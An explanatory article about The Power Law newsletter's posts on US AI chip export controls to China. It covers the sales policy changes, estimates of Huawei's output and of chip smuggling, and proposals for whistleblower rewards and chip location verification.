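# Peter Wildeford's newsletter The Power Law on AI chip export controls and smuggling

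## What is The Power Law, and what did it publish about AI chips?

The Power Law is a newsletter about artificial intelligence, national security and forecasting. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, publishes it on Substack. In 2025 and early 2026 it ran a handful of posts on AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. Most of these posts concern US export controls, which prohibit sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence to do so. Wildeford and a fellow contributor, Erich Grunewald, wanted the United States to keep its limits on chip sales to China and get better at catching smugglers.

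Reletter's early 2026 directory entry for *The Power Law* lists three writers and 61 issues, all free to read. All three writers have ties to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research institute. Grunewald's biography there lists him as a senior researcher. The third writer, Oscar Delaney, came to AI policy research after some time in biosecurity and quantitative trading, and says he speaks for himself. Wildeford writes that he works on policy "to shape AI for prosperity and human freedom".

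The newsletter's selling point is Wildeford's record at forecasting, which means putting probabilities on future events and keeping score. Wildeford advertised it on the discussion forum LessWrong as "forecast-driven analysis about AI, national security, innovation, and emerging technology". His biographical notes claim a place in the top 1% of forecasters every year since 2022, and a global rank in the top 20 at "PvP" forecasting (player versus player, a term from gaming). Wildeford (2025) headed a September post in *The Power Law* about his own methods "#3 Top Forecaster". These are self-descriptions, and they don't name the contests behind the ranks. A good score also covers only questions that eventually have an answer. Whether the United States ought to sell a given chip to China isn't quite that sort of question, though it depends on many forecasts, such as how fast Chinese firms can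 raise their own output. Wildeford publicly withdrew one prediction on LessWrong, that a ten-gigawatt OpenAI computing cluster would be running by around 2027 or 2028, and said that he had spoken "too quickly".

### Why the United States controls AI chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to secure "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI that multiply a state's power. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens its account of the Biden-era controls with that statement. A government that wants only a fixed lead can sell last year's chips with little worry, but one that wants the largest possible lead gives up some of it with every useful chip it sells. That difference explains much of the later dispute over chips that were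 no longer Nvidia's best.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first controls on AI chips in October 2022. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, one strategic purpose of those rules, and of an update in October 2023, was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI" and of high-performance computing. Chips suit that purpose better than AI's other ingredients, such as researchers, who can change countries, and published methods, which spread in seconds. Chips are physical objects, and the most powerful ones come from very few places. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

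BIS was worried about the diversion of physical goods well before 2025. In a further update in December 2024, it added 140 Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean entities to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that US exporters may supply only under special licensing rules. CSIS says they were added because of the risk of diversion. In the same update, BIS listed warning signs that should prompt exporters to check a customer more closely, and offered exemptions to countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopt matching controls.

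Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed the controls for years. He argues that they encourage China to develop its own alternatives and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). Wildeford's "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls" seems, from its title, to be a reply to that argument. Z.ai is a Chinese AI developer, and Huawei is China's best-known maker of AI chips.

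### How the sales policy changed

Under these controls, BIS sets a performance threshold, and chips above it need a licence. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell below the threshold. The first two, the A800 and H800, were strong processors with slower links between chips. The October 2023 update covered both, and Nvidia then brought out the H20, which had much less raw processing power and could again be sold to China without a licence.

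That lasted until April 2025, when Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence for the H20 as well. The requirement was not formally a ban, but Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes its effect as a halt. In July the Trump administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, a reversal that Fortune ties to a truce in the trade war with China. Sullivan's reasoning was that the controls protected a lead the United States had to keep, but the administration was now treating them as something to bargain with.

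In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its permitted AI chips to China if it handed over 15% of the revenue. A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed whether the arrangement might harm partnerships with other countries and whether it was in effect a direct tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. The deal is also odd as policy, because taking a share of the revenue doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose to national security, and there is little reason to demand the money if they pose none. Between April and August, H20 sales were halted, allowed again, and then made subject to the fee.

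On 8 December 2025, the United States took a larger step and approved exports of the H200 to China. Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the government's cut was 25% this time. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before its current Blackwell chips, and Nvidia had not weakened it to satisfy any rule. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, rated the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20 and expected developers to keep training frontier models with it throughout 2026. IFP called such sales a substantial departure from the administration's own strategy of denying powerful compute to rivals.

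It remained unclear whether Chinese companies would buy the chips once the US allowed it. Wang and Delach describe a debate among Chinese commentators, some favouring faster progress and others independence from American suppliers. Meanwhile, BIS turned the president's decision into regulation with a rule of 13 January 2026 covering the H200 and equally powerful chips. Exporters still had to apply for a licence, but BIS would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

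By the end of 2026, policy was shifting toward tighter controls, after a scandal over Nvidia chips that had reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) reported a new BIS rule and more legislation on the way. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thought the scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter restrictions more likely from both the White House and Congress (EconoTimes, *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*, 2026).

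### The posts

The table lists posts on AI chips, and on the companies that sell and buy them, from August and September 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. It does not cover all 61 issues. It would leave out any posts on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed Washington in early 2025, or on the scandal of November 2026. The like and comment counts for the 2025 posts date from late September 2025, and those for the last post from early 2026.

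| Date | Post | Author | Subject | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls" | Wildeford | Why the US should not loosen its chip restrictions | 26 | 2 |
| 1 September 2025 | "Compute is a strategic resource" | Grunewald | Why computing power still decides the AI race | 29 | 7 |
| 5 September 2025 | "Explainer: How AI Chips Are Made" | Grunewald | How manufacturers produce the chips | 23 | 1 |
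| 25 September 2025 | "OpenAI, NVIDIA, and Oracle: Breaking Down $100B Bets on AGI" | Wildeford | How suppliers' financing of their customers ties the stock market to AI | 47 | 15 |
| Early 2026 | "The case for paying whistleblowers to report on export violations" | Grunewald (guest post) | Why the government should reward people who report illegal exports | 33 | 10 |

The September 25 post is about finance and is included here only because it involves Nvidia. Grunewald wrote three of the other four posts. When a reader of "Compute is a strategic resource" thanked both men, the reader was told that the piece was all Grunewald's work. Although Wildeford's name is on the masthead, Grunewald made most of the newsletter's case on chips during these months.

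The posts appeared close to changes in export policy. Wildeford published his August post after the July reversal on the H20 and a few days before news of the 15% deal. In the subtitle, he warned that loosening restrictions "now" would surrender America's technological advantage. Grunewald's two September posts came within a month of the deal, although no title on the home page between 6 August and 25 September mentions it. The guest post on whistleblowers came out between a piece on the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and one on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. That was about when BIS was moving to allow exports of the H200.

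Some of this material also appeared outside the newsletter. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* has the same title as Grunewald's September essay and likens compute to oil and steel capacity. Grunewald (2025) proposed the whistleblower programme in Lawfare on 16 June 2025, more than half a year before the guest post. That article, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, used the rewards programme of the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, as its model. The Power Law was therefore partly a second outlet for research its contributors were already doing. By the time of the guest post, Grunewald was a former contributor and had just started The Substrate, a blog on AI and compute, with others from the compute policy team at IAPS.

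### Who read them

Subscriber numbers for the newsletter are behind Reletter's paywall, so likes and comments are the best public measure, though a rough one because many people read without liking or commenting. On the home page in late September 2025, the three posts on how chips work and why the US should control them were fairly clearly less popular than the other five. They had 26, 29 and 23 likes, an average of 26, while the others averaged about 60. The only other post with fewer than 30 likes was a list of job openings in AI policy, which had 29.

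The posts' ages don't explain the gap in likes. Wildeford's post on GPT-5, a new OpenAI model, appeared two days after the one on Z.ai and Huawei and had 119 likes, while the earlier post had 26. A review of a book on whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone had 73 likes after a week. The gap continued into 2026, when the whistleblower post had 33 likes and the one on Maduro had 142. The whistleblower post drew ten comments, though, two more than the post on the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had twice as many likes.

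The reader comments on "Compute is a strategic resource" are more informative than the counts, because several disputed its argument. One reader accepted the comparison with oil but pointed out that companies manufacture compute, so nobody will discover a supply of it in a strategically important place. Another compared data centres to the optical fibre that telecoms firms laid in the late 1990s, much of which went unused after transmission technology improved. This reader thought data centres could go the same way if a breakthrough let 99% of uses run on a tenth of the installed chips. The sharpest critic called the argument circular: high valuations justify spending on compute, the spending makes compute look strategic, and that appearance supports the valuations, all without any productivity gains. This objection challenges the premise that Grunewald's essay shares with the export controls,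 that large amounts of compute provide an advantage worth denying to a rival.

There is no sign that any official, journalist or think tank has cited the newsletter's chip posts, though Wildeford himself has been quoted. In December 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a list of Wildeford's objections to the H200 decision in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. One objection was that the decision gives China access to chips about two years ahead of what it can make itself. The list came from short comments on the news, not from a Power Law post. That another widely read writer on AI thought Wildeford's opinion on chips worth repeating is some evidence of his standing in the debate, but it doesn't show that his longer posts reached people beyond the newsletter's readers.

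## Why did The Power Law oppose selling China more advanced chips?

In late July 2025, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.5, an AI model that anyone could download. Within days, the technology entrepreneur Aaron Ginn cited it in the Wall Street Journal as proof that the export controls had backfired. In *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), Ginn wrote that GLM-4.5 was priced at 13% of DeepSeek's cost, matched Western models at coding and reasoning, and ran on only eight H20 chips.

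Wildeford published the opposite view on 6 August, the day after the op-ed went online, in a post whose title denied that Z.ai or Huawei was defeating the controls. The timing and the echo of Ginn's headline make the post look like a direct answer, although Jensen Huang had been making similar arguments to Ginn's for years. Wildeford's position requires both threats to be unreal, because there would be little point in denying China chips if Z.ai could build first-rate models with very few of them, or if Huawei could make enough in China, however many a good model needs.

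Ginn's evidence about Z.ai is weaker than it sounds. Eight H20s are enough to run one copy of GLM-4.5, but training the model or serving millions of users at once takes far more chips. The H20 is also an American chip, so the model's performance on it is little evidence of how Z.ai would manage without American hardware.

On 10 August, the same newspaper published a reply from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, titled *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025). CNAS described the controls as a "strategic speed bump" that nobody had meant as a wall, and pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, considered them the company's biggest constraint. Liang had said in 2024 that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", a remark quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and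 Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The claim that the controls slow China down is modest but hard to test, because a defender can always say that a Chinese success would have come sooner without them. Testing it requires estimates of how many chips China can get and how much more it could do with extra ones.

### The comparison with oil and steel

Grunewald's "Compute is a strategic resource", which followed on 1 September, explains why those numbers should matter. In the IAPS version, Grunewald compares compute to oil and steel capacity in four ways: it is highly useful to economies and armies, a few countries and companies hold most of it, governments can control it, and there is never enough of it.

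The evidence that compute is useful is mostly how much companies are willing to pay for it. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled almost every year since 2019. Developers need compute to train models, run experiments, generate artificial training data and serve users. For over a decade, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, though Grunewald accepts that nobody knows whether this will continue. Grunewald supports the military half of the claim with little beyond the analogy with oil.

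The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the market for AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Grunewald argues that this concentration makes compute easier to control than oil, which the United States stopped supplying to Japan in 1941.

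Scarcity is the least obvious of the four, since the world has more compute every year. Grunewald points to the price of a flagship Nvidia processor, which has tripled in five years after adjusting for inflation. Better algorithms haven't ended the shortage. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, for roughly a tenth of the training cost, but developers who learn to do more with each chip generally train bigger models and serve more people.

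Grunewald also disputes John Villasenor's argument for the Brookings Institution that "scarcity fosters innovation". Villasenor expected the controls to teach Chinese companies to use compute efficiently, and thought China would be formidable once it could also make leading chips. Grunewald replies that nobody acts as if having less compute were an advantage. Countries negotiate to import AI chips instead of taxing them, companies don't sell off their chips, and universities, which have little compute, matter less and less to the field. This is a good answer to the view that scarcity is desirable in itself. But Villasenor's claim was about scarcity followed by abundance, and buyers' behavior in 2025 can't settle that.

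### Why China struggles to make more

Four days after the essay, Wildeford's newsletter ran Grunewald's explainer on how AI chips are made. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data, and China has trouble with both.

China has trouble making logic dies partly because it lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked a sale to SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes dies for Huawei. SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, and according to AI Frontiers, it could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. Instead, SMIC has to print fine circuits in repeated passes with older equipment, which is slower and costs more. The research group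 Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting.

Huawei could make up for low density with larger dies, but a larger share of them would fail. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. At one defect per five square centimetres, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 26% of 665 mm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 45% of 400 mm² dies. Those are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size for this reason.

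Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in volume. In 2025, Chinese companies relied partly on a stockpile of more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, which they had built up before US restrictions took effect in December 2024.

### A worked example for 2025

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four or more. A US Commerce official told Congress that the number would be only 200,000. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and Epoch estimated 800,000. All three figures are below one million, so using that round number would be generous.

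Foreign parts probably explain some of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues count 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC, enough for up to 1.45 million 910C chips, which contain two each. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company obtained more than two million of these dies illegally, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies alongside South Korean memory. The higher estimates therefore reflect China's ability to evade the controls as well as its ability to manufacture chips.

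Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, by Epoch's estimate, and they were much stronger. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best. Multiplying the gap in numbers by the gap in strength gives the following:

| Huawei chips in 2025 | Nvidia chips per Huawei chip | Nvidia's compute as a multiple of Huawei's | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
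|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 22.5 | about 113 | 0.9% |
| 800,000 | 5.6 | about 28 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | about 23 | 4.4% |

These results are rough. The table overstates Nvidia's lead in one respect, because many of the chips it sold were weaker than its best, and understates it in another, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more work out of each chip. CFR puts Huawei at about 5% even on generous assumptions. Huawei's share is tiny whether it makes 200,000 chips or a million, so the dispute over its output matters less than it seems to.

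Imported chips matter more when China makes fewer of its own. In 2024 it legally imported around a million chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. IFP's *The H20 Problem* counted another 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, awaiting export to companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. That is more chips than Huawei made in all of 2025 on any of these estimates, but the whole order would have the raw computing power of only about 200,000 H200s. The H20 is better suited to running models than to training them.

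### The case for selling, and the replies

Huawei's history is the best evidence for the critics. After the United States cut it off from American technology, Huawei came back in September 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* treats this as a full recovery from the ban. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the phone and DeepSeek's models as cases of Chinese companies adapting to restrictions.

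Trump administration officials feared that a fixed limit on American chips would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei could match that limit, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. In their view, selling H20s would keep some Chinese customers away from Huawei and keep Chinese programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's software tools. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports the CUDA argument but disagrees with it. Epoch is sceptical that Huawei can catch up, but accepts that when Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, and its software and later designs improve.

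CNAS replied that customer loyalty doesn't work this way in China, where leaders were backing replacements for Nvidia well before Washington restricted its sales. In its view, Beijing will buy American chips only until domestic ones are good enough, so selling more of them doesn't create lasting dependence. Events in 2026 supported CNAS. After the United States approved the H200, Beijing blocked purchases, and by April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, according to the newsletter AI Central. But the episode also counts against Grunewald's argument that countries' eagerness to import chips is a sign that scarcity brings no advantage. Beijing was evidently willing to accept a shortage if it gave Chinese chipmakers customers. The research firm Gavekal expects Beijing to tolerate some of the harm from the tighter US rules of late 2026 for much the same reason.

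The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that some who doubt the controls on chips take a middle position and want stricter controls on the machines that make them. The United States would then sell China chips while making it hard for China to produce its own. Grunewald cites both kinds of control as proof that governments can restrict compute, but Huawei's low output is strong evidence that the controls on machines have succeeded. It supports the controls on chips only indirectly, by showing how much China stands to gain from imports.

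Restricting chip sales to China does cost American companies money. Brookings puts Nvidia's H20 sales at $12–15 billion in 2024, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion when the government restricted the chip in 2025. The scarcity that Grunewald describes partly offsets the loss, because while customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, manufacturing capacity that doesn't serve China can serve them. But this doesn't help with finished chips that Nvidia designed for China, and it holds only while the shortage lasts. There was little sign by mid-2025 that Huawei was taking foreign markets. AI Frontiers found one announced deal to use Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. Chinese companies may have found another way into those markets since then. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that they give their models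 away abroad to sell the technology around them.

Time is the hardest issue for defenders of the controls. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whose view ICLE summarises, doubts that the controls can work over the long run. If major advances in AI are ten or more years away, China will probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost Nvidia sales and given China a reason to build that industry faster. Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the Huawei production estimate above, likewise expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term unless AI has a large effect soon.

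The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* answers that the controls were always meant to prolong an American lead through a critical period, not to work indefinitely. Even on this view, the argument depends on timing. It is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a few years, but much less so to someone who expects it in the 2040s. Grunewald's case depends less on a date, because it assumes that compute may turn into many kinds of mental labour over "the coming decade or decades". However, the longer that takes, the more time Huawei has to catch up.

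Epoch's projections suggest that the controls can hold China back until at least 2030. In a scenario optimistic for China, where its capacity to make HBM grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would produce about 12–18% as much compute in 2030 as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### How the argument fared in 2026

Wildeford's claim about Huawei has held up well. In October 2025, RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* cited forecasts that by 2026 Huawei would be making five million chips a year comparable to the 910C. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Epoch also converts each company's output into the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By this measure, Huawei produces less than 4% as much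 compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty.

Even that output depends heavily on foreign memory. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and thinks Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

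Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. It plans to ship systems in late 2026 that link up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch considers this the area where Huawei competes best, though messages between distant chips can run into congestion. Linking chips also doesn't relieve the chip shortage. Alderson estimates in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that China needs roughly ten times as many chips as a buyer of Nvidia's latest to serve the same number of requests.

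Z.ai has been a harder case for Wildeford's argument. In 2026 the company said it had trained its GLM-5 family of models on roughly 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, with no Nvidia hardware at any stage. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon* that the controls had "evidently failed". GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of command-line work, compared with 84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

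There are reasons to doubt the training claim. After the first GLM-5 came out, cherryteastain and erwald, two users of the technology forum Hacker News, argued about which chips Z.ai had used. Erwald was about 95% sure they were Nvidia's, or at least not Huawei's. In its announcement, Z.ai mentioned *deploying* GLM-5 on Chinese chips, which means running a finished model, but not training it on them. Z.ai had heavily publicized training a small image model on Huawei chips a month earlier, so its silence about a far more impressive feat seemed odd. An anonymous forum comment is weak evidence, and Z.ai's explicit statement outweighs an argument from silence. But DeepSeek's experience makes the doubt reasonable. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

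Z.ai's account, if true, shows that a Chinese company can train a good model without Nvidia chips, but not that China has plenty of compute. Huawei's newer 910C has about 60% of an H100's performance at running models, so 100,000 of the weaker 910Bs are worth fewer than 60,000 H100s. That is under a tenth of what Huawei will produce in 2026 and a small fraction of Nvidia's output. The Huawei chips may not have been wholly Chinese either, since many of Huawei's parts came from abroad.

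There is less doubt that Chinese chips can run AI models. All About Industries' *Zhipu is running a new AI model on more than 100,000 Chinese* (Zhipu is Z.ai's former name) reports that Z.ai said in August 2026 that all the traffic for a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had gone through more than 100,000 Chinese chips. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Chinese chips from the start, although Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that it was probably trained on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. In 2025 a defender of the controls could still argue that they would limit China most in running models. DeepSeek had restricted access to one of its models early that year, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

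The case for the controls has weakened most on the quality of Chinese models. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that limits on chips had not seriously slowed Chinese models' progress, though it thought a gap might open once American companies built much larger clusters. A year later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which was within one generation of the American frontier on independent measures, according to Sharma. Some larger gaps remain. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China* cites Z.ai's own results on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78%.

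No one yet knows how much closer Chinese developers would be with unrestricted access to American chips. Large legal sales of the H200 might have given some indication if Beijing had let its companies buy the chips.

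## How did its writers propose to stop chip smuggling?

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips have bought many from smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, which is roughly a third of all the compute in China and about three-quarters of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Grunewald proposed paying insiders who report illegal exports, first in Lawfare and then in the guest post for The Power Law. Outside the newsletter, Grunewald also backed technical checks on chips' locations.

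### How many chips get through

Epoch's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the diversions of exported chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

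Much of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch allows for anything from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 282,000 known H100-equivalents imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% is discovered and 2.8 million if only 10% is, before any reduction for weak allegations. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Most of the allegations on Epoch's list were still unproven in court when it published.

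Epoch's estimate relies partly on work by the newsletter's writers. Its method for the Chinese end comes from a CNAS paper by Grunewald and Fist, who estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Another newsletter, ChinaTalk, also based its estimate on that paper. The three estimates roughly agree, but because two of them draw on the third, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

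Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputes Jensen Huang's statement, made on a trip to Taiwan, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", reporting that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s. The largest prosecution is even harder to reconcile with Huang's statement. On 19 March 2026, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers in California around Nvidia's chips. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, Liaw and two colleagues allegedly sent servers to China through Taiwan and intermediaries in south-east Asia, forging documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits.

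Prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of what the front company ordered also went there. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant.

### Paying insiders to report

If the allegation is true, the dummy servers show why an inspection can fail. Dummies can fool an auditor who counts machines in a warehouse, but the employees who ordered them or shipped the real servers know what happened. BIS also has very few people to carry out inspections. When Grunewald wrote the Lawfare article in June 2025, a single export control officer covered all of south-east Asia and Australasia.

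Insiders can also supply evidence, such as internal emails, that a company knew it was breaking the rules. BIS often lacks this evidence, and a missing server alone doesn't provide it. Exporters face criminal penalties only if they break the rules wilfully, and Grunewald says that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without proof that a company knew what it was doing. An outside research firm, TechInsights, discovered the TSMC dies in Huawei's chips and alerted TSMC, which reported the violation to the US authorities after many of the dies had already gone to China.

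The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose programme Grunewald took as a model, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion under a 2010 law. In one case the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement for using customers' money in its own trading, and the SEC later gave three insiders $83 million, or 20% of the settlement. Grunewald concedes that there has been little research on the programme's effect on lawbreaking, though existing work suggests it has reduced accounting fraud and deterred insider trading.

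Grunewald supported the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in April 2025. Under the bill, employees of exporters, server makers, resellers or data centres could report export-control violations to BIS in confidence and would be protected against retaliation. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to open a formal investigation if it was, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. The whistleblower would receive between 10% and 30% of any penalty BIS collected. Penalties would also go into a dedicated fund to run the programme, so Congress would not have to provide new money.

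In April 2023, BIS fined Seagate, a maker of disk drives, $300 million over sales to Huawei. If the programme had existed and an insider's report had led to that fine, the reward would have been between $30 million and $90 million. Few cases are that large, and the median yearly total of export penalties since 1996 is only $13 million, adjusted for inflation. But BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, and AI servers are expensive. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers reached China in two months. The maximum fine for those sales would be $1.02 billion, and the largest possible reward would be $306 million.

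Grunewald considers several objections. The fund would start empty and would need penalties to pay for the work that produces them. Grunewald thinks a typical year's $13 million in penalties would be enough to start, although that is only about 7% of BIS's $191 million budget. Staging a violation to collect the reward would lose money for anyone who had to pay the penalty themselves, since a $10 million fine would earn them at most $3 million. Employees might also exaggerate, or go straight to BIS without telling their employer. The SEC handles these problems by taking reports under oath, banning people who file frivolous ones, and rewarding those who raise the problem internally first.

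Foreign resellers are a harder problem. Many smugglers appear to work through small companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If such a company has no American assets, BIS may never collect a fine from it, so its employees have little reason to risk reporting it. Grunewald replies that many of the companies involved are large and within reach of American law. He gives Super Micro as an example, citing earlier allegations that its products had reached Russia. The arrests nine months later supported this reply, since half of the alleged smuggling on Epoch's list involves Super Micro's servers. However, prosecutors charged individuals and not the company. That limits any reward, which is a share of the money collected, because a few employees can't pay as much as a large manufacturer could.

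In June, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) reported that the Senate had passed the bill and that it was pending in the House.

### Checking where a chip is

Rewards work only if somebody is willing to talk. Grunewald and Fist therefore also recommended software that verifies a chip's location. One way to do it is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time puts a ceiling on how far away the chip can be:

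*d* ≤ *vt*/2

Here *d* is the distance, *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time, which is halved to get the time one way. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The chip could be in a Malaysian data centre, but not on the Chinese mainland or even on Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

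A slow reply proves much less, because congestion can delay a signal from the building next door. The method also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who copied it could use a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours location checks, accepts that smugglers can fool software but expects the checks to deter large-scale smuggling. According to Reuters, Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. That is a good sign for the basic technology, but it doesn't show that the checks would work against an owner trying to hide a chip's location.

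Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory, on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). None of the newsletter's five posts on chips is about this bill, and there is no sign that Wildeford has endorsed it. Grunewald and Fist's paper is evidence only of support for the technique.

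The bill has become looser since its introduction. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted periodic audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives Commerce a year and lets it choose among the methods, so the timed signal is now optional.

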